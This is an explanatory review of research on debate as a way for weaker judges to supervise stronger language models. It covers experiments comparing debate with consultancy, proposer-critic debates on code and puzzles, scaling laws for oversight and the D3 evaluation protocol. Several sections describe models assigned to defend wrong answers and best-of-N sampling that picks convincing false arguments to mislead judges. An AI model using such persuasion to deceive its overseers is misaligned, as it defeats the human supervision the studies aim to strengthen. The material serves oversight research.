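In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their decisions, and 94% of those were correct.

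It is not certain why GPT-4 failed to help in one study while GPT-4-Turbo succeeded in another. Michael and colleagues suspected that they had not worked hard enough on their prompts. Khan and colleagues had a newer model, spent weeks revising their prompts, and selected the best of many speeches. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters mostly used quotes that matched the story.

These models all date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable. Elasky and colleagues tested debate with newer models in 2026, but their judge could see the whole problem, so their results do not show how well debate works when the source is hidden. Anyone who repeats these experiments with current models will have to check that the judge does not already know the stories. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had seen them in training. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo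 judge scored 48% with no arguments, so it apparently did not remember the answers, but a newer judge might.

### Why the early experiments found no gain

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates helped when the earlier ones had not. The judges could not read the story, they could ask the debaters questions, and the debates had no fixed end, so debaters always had to be ready to defend a claim. Michael and colleagues did not test these explanations, but later experiments provide evidence about two of them.

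The judge's questions do not seem to matter much. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and human judges were equally accurate in both. When a model asked the questions, model judges became less accurate.

Model judges did not need more rounds either. Radhakrishnan's debaters gave one speech each, and the judge still did 6 to 11 percentage points better than the blind judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates, using debaters trained on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. People may benefit more from extra rounds. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates human judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

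That leaves access to the story as the most likely explanation, although none of these experiments changed only this. With the story and the quotes, the judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues were already right about three quarters of the time. In the one-turn experiment, they could also click on a quote to see it in context, so they had less need for an opponent to point out what it had left out. The judges in the later experiments could learn this only from an opponent.

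The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared quotes plus arguments with quotes alone, while Khan and colleagues mainly compared debate with no information or with a single consultant. When Khan and colleagues did test quotes alone, their model judge was more accurate than when it read arguments too. Both groups found that quotes helped, and neither found that adding arguments helped further.

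### How persuasive debaters affect the judge

If debate is to work with future models, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. Khan and colleagues measured skill by persuasiveness, which is how often a debater wins. They chose this measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, which nobody will know when people use debate in practice.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so two debaters argue each question twice, swapping answers the second time. A debater's win rate is the average over both assignments, and the debater with a win rate above one half is the more persuasive.

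To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues turned win rates into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 when it chose each speech from 16 versions, and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60 with the same method. This 201-point difference means GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between the two.

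The experimenters can also raise a model's persuasiveness without training it.

1. The debater writes several versions of its next speech, and the program checks the quotes in each.
2. Each version goes into a copy of the transcript beside a placeholder for the opponent's speech: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
3. A second model, which cannot read the story, estimates the probability that a judge would choose the debater's answer.
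4. The version with the highest probability goes into the real debate.

This is called best-of-*N* sampling, where *N* is the number of versions. The second model isn't told which answer is right, so it can choose a convincing but false argument as easily as a good one.

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four models by varying the amount of sampling and revision. They rated each debater separately for defending right answers and for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended right answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same model then debated each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating.

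With consultants, by contrast, sampling helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, so the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve when choosing among several versions, and no opponent was there to expose the deception.

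This supports the hope that pressure to win a debate will favour the truth, but the more persuasive debaters also used more quotes that matched the story, so judges may have become more accurate because they had better evidence. Persuasiveness also depends on who is judging. Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 with the best of four versions, far above GPT-3.5, but people were about equally accurate when judging debates by either model, and less accurate than when judging debates by GPT-4-Turbo.

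Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy, although training and sampling both made the debaters more persuasive. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, so neither could point out a specific false claim the other had made. He thought the models might be too weak for the link to appear.

### Better evidence or better judgement

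A sceptic could say that debate in this setting only delivers evidence. The judge starts with none of the story and naturally does better once the debaters pass on parts of it. On this view, the experiments do not show that arguing helps anyone to judge.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story and 75.6% of the time when it relied on debate. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no information and one with the whole story, so a judge should read the source when it can.

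Debate also failed when Khan and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten public benchmarks. On nine of them, the judge was less accurate than when it answered directly with the best of several standard prompts. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also had Claude 2, a weaker model, judge GPT-4 debaters on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The arguments did not improve its accuracy.

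These failures may be partly due to the models' limitations. Khan and colleagues thought Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments. They also thought the GPT-4 debaters did not know enough to make a good case on very difficult science questions.

But the amount of evidence cannot explain the whole gain. When Michael and colleagues ran debates between people, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, less than the 5.8% they saw in consultancies, yet they were more accurate in the debates. This is probably because a consultant can quote at length and still leave out the lines that matter.

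The remaining issue is whether the two sides need to respond to each other or whether the judge only needs to hear both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant responds to the other.

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
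|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of the nine-point difference between debate and a single consultant. On the harder ones, it accounts for a little over five of the nine points, which leaves 3.7 points for the exchange between the debaters. The objection is therefore largely right about where the gain comes from. But evidence chosen by two opposing sides is more useful than evidence chosen by one, which is valuable when the judge can't read the source.

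### Whether forced consultancy is a fair comparison

The consultants in these studies had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which Elasky and colleagues consider unfair to consultancy. Fabien Roger had already proposed open consultancy in 2024, in which the model chooses what to argue for.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, *r* the judge's accuracy in those cases, and *w* the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer. The judge's overall accuracy is then

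*qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*.

In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right about 60% of the time when the consultant defended a wrong answer. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so if consultants defended the right answer half the time, judges were right in about 88% of those cases. At these rates, a consultant who was right 86% of the time would bring the judge to 84%, the same accuracy as debate. Careful readers of QuALITY stories are right at least that often. Debate might therefore have no advantage over one honest expert who has read the story.

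Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the harsher condition. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the models may learn to give answers that only sound right. A consultant who defends wrong answers represents the worst result of such training.

This is a good reply if the aim is to supervise a model that might be wrong or dishonest. Letting the consultant choose its answer raises *q*, which improves the overall score even if the judge gets no better at catching mistakes, and *w* matters more for supervision. But someone deciding whether to add a second debater to an ordinary assistant needs the comparison with a consultant that chooses its own answer, because the debate would replace that kind of consultant.

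Forcing a model to defend wrong answers does not always make consultancy look worse. When GPT-4 was the consultant, human judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one. GPT-4 was so bad at lying that its attempts often gave the answer away. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of 16 speeches, was much better at misleading people. This form of consultancy is therefore harder to beat when the consultant is a poor liar.

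## Judges who see the whole problem and the proposed answer

When a judge has the whole problem and the proposed answer, the debaters have no missing text to supply and can only point out flaws, such as a step in a proof that does not follow or an input that makes a program fail. This helps if the judge can check a flaw once a debater points it out, but otherwise the judge has to choose between two confident claims.

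In this setting, the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments need such gaps in ability because future models will probably not only know more than their supervisors but also reason better.

### Debates on nine sets of questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and direct judging on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Every question had two possible answers. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five others were text questions with nothing hidden from the judge: school mathematics, logic puzzles, very difficult science questions, a broad set of exam questions and a set about common misconceptions. The ninth had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

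Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. As in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of question, but its results against direct judging were mixed. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though reading the article helped more. On the text questions with nothing hidden, whether debate helped depended on the judge.

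| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with direct judging |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and there debate made no significant difference (*p* = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as able as the debaters, so we can learn little from its results about supervising a stronger model. The other two judges come closest to the case of a weaker model supervising a stronger one, and they gained little or nothing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports results in line with these.

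Wrong verdicts sometimes resulted from the judge's mistakes or from ambiguous questions. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Six of the 12 questions about misconceptions were ambiguous, and the debater for the wrong answer had chosen an interpretation that supported its case.

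Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges lacked practice, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, not on judging debates. Some training in judging might help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding did not help and often lowered accuracy, possibly because a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

### Assigned and chosen positions

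Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer. They added a matching format, open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer and the other must oppose it.

To do this, they reused the existing debates. They asked the debater model each question directly, then labelled the debater who had defended the model's answer as the protagonist. The model's answer was right on 88% of the questions with articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

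The new labels cannot change debate's overall accuracy, because every debate already had a debater on each side. Consultancy improved, because a consultant that chooses its own answer defends a wrong one far less often, and debate lost its lead. Open consultancy was more accurate on the questions with articles. On the other questions, the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge, and consultancy was better for weaker judges.

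As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge reaches the right verdict on the following numbers of questions.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is right (84 questions) | 80 | 72 |
| Model's answer is wrong (16 questions) | 3 | 8 |
| All 100 questions | 83 | 80 |

Now suppose the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. If the judge is right in 95% of cases when the consultant defends the right answer and 35% when it defends the wrong one, the judge's overall accuracy is 65%. The judge's 80% accuracy in the same debates would be 15 points higher than with assigned consultancy and three points lower than with open consultancy.

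In this example, the judge catches eight of the model's 16 wrong answers with debate but only three with consultancy, an advantage that overall accuracy does not show. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in open debate, where judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Catching wrong answers matters if developers use the verdicts to train the model, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

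### A proposer and a critic

Elasky and colleagues let both debaters choose their positions. Because the critic is free to agree, the judge learns something from which side it takes. In open debate, the opponent always objects, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects.

In the proposer-critic debate, the critic reads the finished solution before taking a side. Both debaters then argue for two rounds, writing at the same time. Consultancy and direct judging use the same solutions, so differences in scores come from what else the judge reads.

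The experiments used two kinds of task with reliable answer keys. The first was 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program must pass hidden tests. The second was 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce a new grid exactly. In each pairing, the same model played proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge.

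The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The scores for the three methods come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated in June 2026. The last column gives the macro-F1 that the critic's own verdicts would have received, calculated from the critics' error rates.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Direct judging | Consultancy | Debate | Critic |
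|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the Gemini models, 15.7 with the Claude models and 14.0 with the larger Qwen pair. The Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt. The other two pairings showed no significant gain, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points.

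The table below shows where the gains come from for the larger Qwen pair. It converts the published error rates into verdicts on 1,000 solutions, of which 737 are correct.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 103 | 176 |

With only two possible verdicts, the F1 score for either one is

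F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *e*),

where *a* is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly and *e* is its total number of errors. In consultancy, *e* is 160 + 35 = 195. The F1 score is 1,404/1,599, or 0.88, for "correct" and 206/401, or 0.51, for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is about 0.70. In debate, *e* falls to 121 and the two scores are 0.92 and 0.74, which average 0.83.

Almost all of the improvement comes from rejecting more wrong solutions. The judge accepted 61% of them after consultancy and 33% after debate. In the three pairings that improved, accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, and the judges rejected no more correct solutions than before.

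The pattern is different when debate is compared with direct judging. Claude Opus 4.5 was too strict when it judged alone, rejecting correct solutions in 21.0% of all verdicts. Debate reduced this to 0.8%, but slightly increased the acceptance of wrong solutions, from 16.0% to 18.5%. The critic mostly helped this judge confirm solutions that the judge could not have found itself.

A commenter on the June post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because judges accept fewer answers after a debate. Elasky and colleagues checked this by calculating the scores of judges that guess at random but accept the same share of answers as the real judges. For the larger Qwen pair, the change in acceptance rate accounted for only about one point of the 14-point gain. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 10.8 points with the Gemini models, 10.9 with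 the Claude models and 7.6 with the larger Qwen pair.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The table supports the condition about the critic's skill. In the three pairings that gained, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge did alone. In the weaker Qwen pair, it was less than one point ahead. With the gpt-oss models, the critic scored lower than the judge, even though it was the larger model.

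The outcome depended on whether the critic checked solutions better than the judge did. It is not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at finding them. The debaters in all five pairings were, since they solved 60 to 74% of the problems but correctly assessed 76 to 91% of the solutions they checked.

On one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch an error it had missed when judging alone. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the subtree sizes add up to a given number. A subtree is a point together with everything below it. For three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the solution alone, it accepted the program after checking the examples in the problem, which all worked. In the debate, the critic explained that the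 minimum was wrong. The judge worked out the correct minimum, tried a case that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

In another debate, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that printed 4 when the input was 0. The right output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. Tracing the program's three lines would have shown that the output was wrong. Instead, the judge falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

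To see how common such failures were, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, for example by tracing the code. In the three pairings that gained, the judges had done some checking in 91 to 100% of their correct verdicts in full debates. The rate was lower in debate than in consultancy for both gpt-oss-20B (31% compared with 82%) and Qwen3-4B (53% compared with 67%). No person checked Opus's labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

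Even the judges that gained may not have been checking the critic very well. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues report the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, which is the share of solutions deserving a given verdict that received it. Recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the gain comes from the critic's better verdicts, which the judge is probably just approving.

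The scores fit this explanation. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's score after debate was within about three points of the critic's own. Someone who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict directly, without a judge. A judge is useful when the critic might be mistaken or dishonest, but these experiments did not include a critic that was trying to mislead.

In a related objection, the commenter said that the method looks more like a "scaffolded grader" than an adversarial debate, and that research on supervision should test debaters who really oppose each other. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial and plan to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats.

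Judges too weak to follow a debate may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one in which two consultants work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### How the judge and its prompt affect the gain

If debate helps because the critic is better than the judge, the gain should shrink as the judge improves. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the same programming debates by replacing the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B, which is as large as the debaters. The score for direct judging rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

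The prompt also made a difference. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defence, find a specific input that fails before rejecting a program, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. These instructions were meant to make the judge careful, but they seem to have encouraged Qwen3.5-35B to invent bugs. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it, claiming that one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the previous line prevented this.

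Without these instructions, consultancy improved from 0.69 to 0.77 and debate from 0.83 to 0.85. Elasky and colleagues therefore consider 7.3 points the better estimate of debate's advantage over consultancy for this pairing. With both the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in a format that the program could not read. Elasky and colleagues did not test the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also be partly due to the prompt.

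More computation does not seem to explain the gains on code. Adding a second consultant, which produced and defended a separate solution, did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added almost nothing.

Elasky and colleagues treat their two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained, and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one condition alone would be enough. Every judge also came from the same model family as its critic. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, so a critic from another family might notice flaws that these critics missed.

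### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

The original experiments left out mathematics because the available problem sets are graded only on the final answer. In trial debates, a critic sometimes approved a correct answer without checking the crucial step that led to it. That verdict would count as right under the answer key, even though the critic had not shown that the solution was sound.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of competition problems, after correcting many of the answers in one of them. The table gives macro-F1 for the three sets combined.

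| Debaters | Judge | Direct judging | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

In mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points with the larger Qwen pair and by 6.4 with the gpt-oss models, which had gained nothing on code. The weaker Qwen pair had no significant gain in accuracy. Much of the gain comes from how badly consultancy did. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that a consultant's defence often persuaded the judge to accept a wrong answer. Debate was clearly better than direct judging only with the larger Qwen pair, by about five points, and it was no better with the gpt-oss models.

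Errors in an answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment, Elasky and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. After a debate, the judge accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it judged alone. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters wrote programs that gave ten dates and the judge accepted them, but the test expected nine. A later review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

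### What happens as the gap in ability widens

The larger Qwen judge was closer in ability to the debaters. Supervisors of future models will probably face a widening gap, as debaters improve faster than the people or models judging them.

Kenton and colleagues compared debaters of different strengths using the Elo ratings described earlier. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate overall. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, however, debaters differed little in their ratings or their effect on accuracy. All of them were more persuasive when defending the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive, unlike in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

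Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested 13 models as both judges and debaters. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o. The debaters argued assigned positions over three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four sets. Two sets had an article that the judge could not see, and in the other two nothing was hidden from the judge. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

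More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets, including both sets with nothing hidden. More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because a stronger dishonest debater also faces a stronger opponent. These results are encouraging because they suggest that improving the judge helps and that improving both debaters does little harm.

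They then estimated how well a weak model could supervise a much stronger one through a chain of intermediate models. In each step, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model in the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that step *i* succeeds. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time, for example, would all succeed about 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest *P*.

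Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate when the gap between the first judge and the final debaters is 400 rating points. Their estimates for three other tests of supervision, such as finding malicious code, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. These rates cannot be compared directly, because a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, whereas random choices almost never succeed in the other tests. The estimate for debate is therefore barely better than guessing, and it moves closer to 50% as the gap widens. It is also uncertain, because the models in the experiment spanned only 274 rating points and the estimate assumes that the same trends continue beyond that range.

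## Advocates who argue for competing evaluations

The judges described so far decided questions that had a right answer. People also use models to grade work that has no right answer, such as two replies to a user that differ in helpfulness. Debaters can argue about which reply deserves the higher score, but researchers can check the verdict only against the opinions of human raters.

### How D3 reaches a verdict

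Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, modelled a debate system on a courtroom. D3 compares two answers to the same question. Advocates each defend one answer. A judge scores the defences, and a jury votes on the winner. The same language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each.

D3 has two protocols. The one-round protocol uses several advocates per answer:

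1. Three advocates for each answer write their defences separately.
2. A model merges the three defences of each answer into one.
3. The judge scores the two merged defences.
4. The jurors read the transcript and vote.

The multi-round protocol, known as SAMRE, has one advocate per answer:

1. Each advocate writes a defence. After the first round, it also sees its opponent's last argument and the judge's feedback.
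2. The judge scores both defences and gives new feedback.
3. A program ends the debate if the difference between the scores has stopped changing, if the debate has used up its budget of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), or after five rounds. Otherwise the advocates write again.
4. The jurors read the transcript and vote.

The judge gives each defence 1 to 20 points on each of six criteria, for a maximum of 120: relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, reasoning, and how well it deals with the opponent's arguments. Because the judge scores the defence rather than the answer itself, a skilful advocate can earn a high score for a poor answer.

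The jury has five members, each with a persona: a retired ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur. Each juror scores both answers and gives reasons. The majority decides the winner, and the judge's score breaks a tie. Jurors do not see one another's votes, so they do not debate as a panel. In the multi-round protocol, however, they all read the judge's scores first, which may push them towards the same verdict.

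### A scoring example

In this invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Answer 1 briefly recommends blotting, cold water and a mild detergent. Answer 2 is longer and better organised, but one of its steps uses chlorine bleach, which damages wool. The multi-round protocol gives these scores, with answer 1's score first in each pair.

| Criterion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
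|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 17, 17 | 17, 16 | 17, 16 |
| Accuracy | 15, 14 | 18, 8 | 19, 7 |
| Depth | 11, 17 | 13, 16 | 13, 16 |
| Clarity | 16, 15 | 16, 15 | 16, 15 |
| Reasoning | 13, 15 | 17, 11 | 17, 10 |
| Reply to opponent | 10, 11 | 17, 9 | 17, 10 |
| Total | 82, 89 | 98, 75 | 99, 74 |

In round 1, the advocate for answer 1 praises its simplicity, and answer 2 leads by 7 points. In its feedback, the judge asks that advocate to say what is wrong with answer 2. In round 2, the advocate points out the bleach in answer 2, and answer 1 leads by 23 points. In round 3, the advocate for answer 2 suggests diluting the bleach, which does not persuade the judge. The lead grows by only 2 points, less than the 3-point limit set for this example, so the debate ends.

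Four jurors vote for answer 1. The business owner prefers the detail in answer 2. Answer 1 wins by four votes to one.

### The mathematical case for more rounds and more advocates

Harrasse and colleagues also argue mathematically that longer debates and larger teams make the verdict more reliable. They treat the gap between the two scores after round *r*, written *δᵣ*, as an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. If the gap has widened in *w* of the *r* rounds, its expected value is

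E[*δᵣ*] = (*α*₀ + *w*) / (*α*₀ + *β*₀ + *r*),

where *α*₀ and *β*₀ represent the assumptions made before the debate. The uncertainty shrinks as *r* grows. If the expected gap approaches the true difference between the answers, the gap therefore settles there too.

The formula counts how often the gap widened but ignores by how much. In the example of the rug, the gap widened in two of three rounds, so with *α*₀ = *β*₀ = 1 the expected gap is 3/5. It would still be 3/5 if the gap had widened by one point in each of those two rounds. The formula also ignores which answer is ahead, so it doesn't capture the most important event in the debate, when one answer overtook the other.

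The proof also does not show that debate finds the true difference, because it assumes that the expected gap approaches that difference. One of the judge's prompts even includes an instruction to give feedback that will make future scores diverge, so a widening gap may reflect the prompt as well as the quality of the answers.

The best of several defences does not always separate a good answer from a bad one more clearly than a single defence does, though this argument for using several advocates is often plausible. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 100, and a defence of the worse one scores 60 or 90 with equal probability. With one advocate each, the expected gap is 100 − 75 = 25 points. With the best of three, the worse answer scores 90 in seven cases out of eight and averages 86.25, so the gap falls to 13.75. D3 also merges the defences instead of choosing the best one,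 so the proof does not describe the system.

One reason to use several advocates is that only one of them has to notice a flaw. If each of three advocates independently has a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The real benefit would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

### D3's agreement with human raters

Harrasse and colleagues compared D3 with four other methods: a single judge; ChatEval and PRD (Peer Rank and Discussion), in which several models discuss the answers; and PandaLM, a model trained specifically for grading. GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, played all the roles in D3. The table shows how often each method's verdict matched the reference verdict, a figure the paper calls accuracy. The last column gives the tokens used per comparison on MT-Bench.

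| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| PandaLM | 75.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% | 1,100 |
| PRD | 76.8% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 3,100 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

According to the published figures, a comparison cost $0.09 with the single judge, $0.31 with one-round D3 and $0.47 with several rounds. The extra rounds raised the cost by about half but raised agreement by little more than one percentage point. With the stopping rule, 58% of 1,200 debates ended by the second round, and the rule saved 40% of the tokens that five rounds would have used. Forcing debates to continue changed only 6% of the verdicts.

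The AUTO-J column may measure how well one version of GPT-4 agrees with another, rather than agreement with people. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, which describes the AUTO-J data, mentions 3,436 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 wrote the verdicts. Harrasse and colleagues tested D3 on the same number of pairs, which may be the same ones.

It is also unclear how much the debate contributed to the results on MT-Bench. When Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury, a single juror without a persona agreed with people 72.5% of the time. Five such jurors reached 81.3%, and five with personas reached 85.1%. Harrasse and colleagues attribute most of the gain to having more jurors.

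The single juror scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge, which saw no debate. If the juror had read a debate, the debate did not improve its score. If the juror had not read one, the rise to 81.3% combines the effects of debate and voting. Testing five jurors who vote without a debate would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report that comparison.

The personas helped mainly on subjective tasks such as writing and role play, where agreement rose from 75.2% to 80.9%. On coding, mathematics and factual questions, it rose only from 80.1% to 80.6%. These figures may come from a different sample than the main table, since agreement on all of MT-Bench cannot be 85.1%, as the table reports, if it is below 81% on both kinds of task. Random sets of five personas from a pool of 50 did about as well as the original five.

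D3's lead over ChatEval also depended on the model. With Llama-3-70B in place of GPT-4-Turbo, one-round D3 agreed with people on 73.9% of 100 MT-Bench questions, compared with 73.1% for ChatEval and 68.3% for a single judge. The lead over ChatEval shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 0.8, a difference too small to mean much on 100 questions.

### Burleigh's test of the multi-round protocol

An earlier, 2024 version of the paper reported that the multi-round protocol beat a single judge by 6 to 8%. In *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method*, Burleigh (2025) argued that the single judge had a poor prompt. It made the model add up its own scores, although models often make arithmetic mistakes. It also did not clearly ask for reasons before scores or mark where each answer began and ended.

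Burleigh wrote a better prompt, which asked for brief reasoning and then a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and had a program do the arithmetic. Using GPT-4o-mini for both, he compared a single judge given this prompt with his own version of the multi-round protocol on 500 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench. He measured agreement with human raters by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa. The single judge scored 0.364 and the debate scored 0.215.

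This result is weaker evidence against debate than it seems, because Burleigh's published code appears to contain two errors. It scores each round with the single judge's prompt, which has no place for the advocates' defences, so the arguments may never have reached the scorer. It also seems to have both advocates defend the first candidate, in which case the experiment did not test a debate. Burleigh's version also left out the jury.

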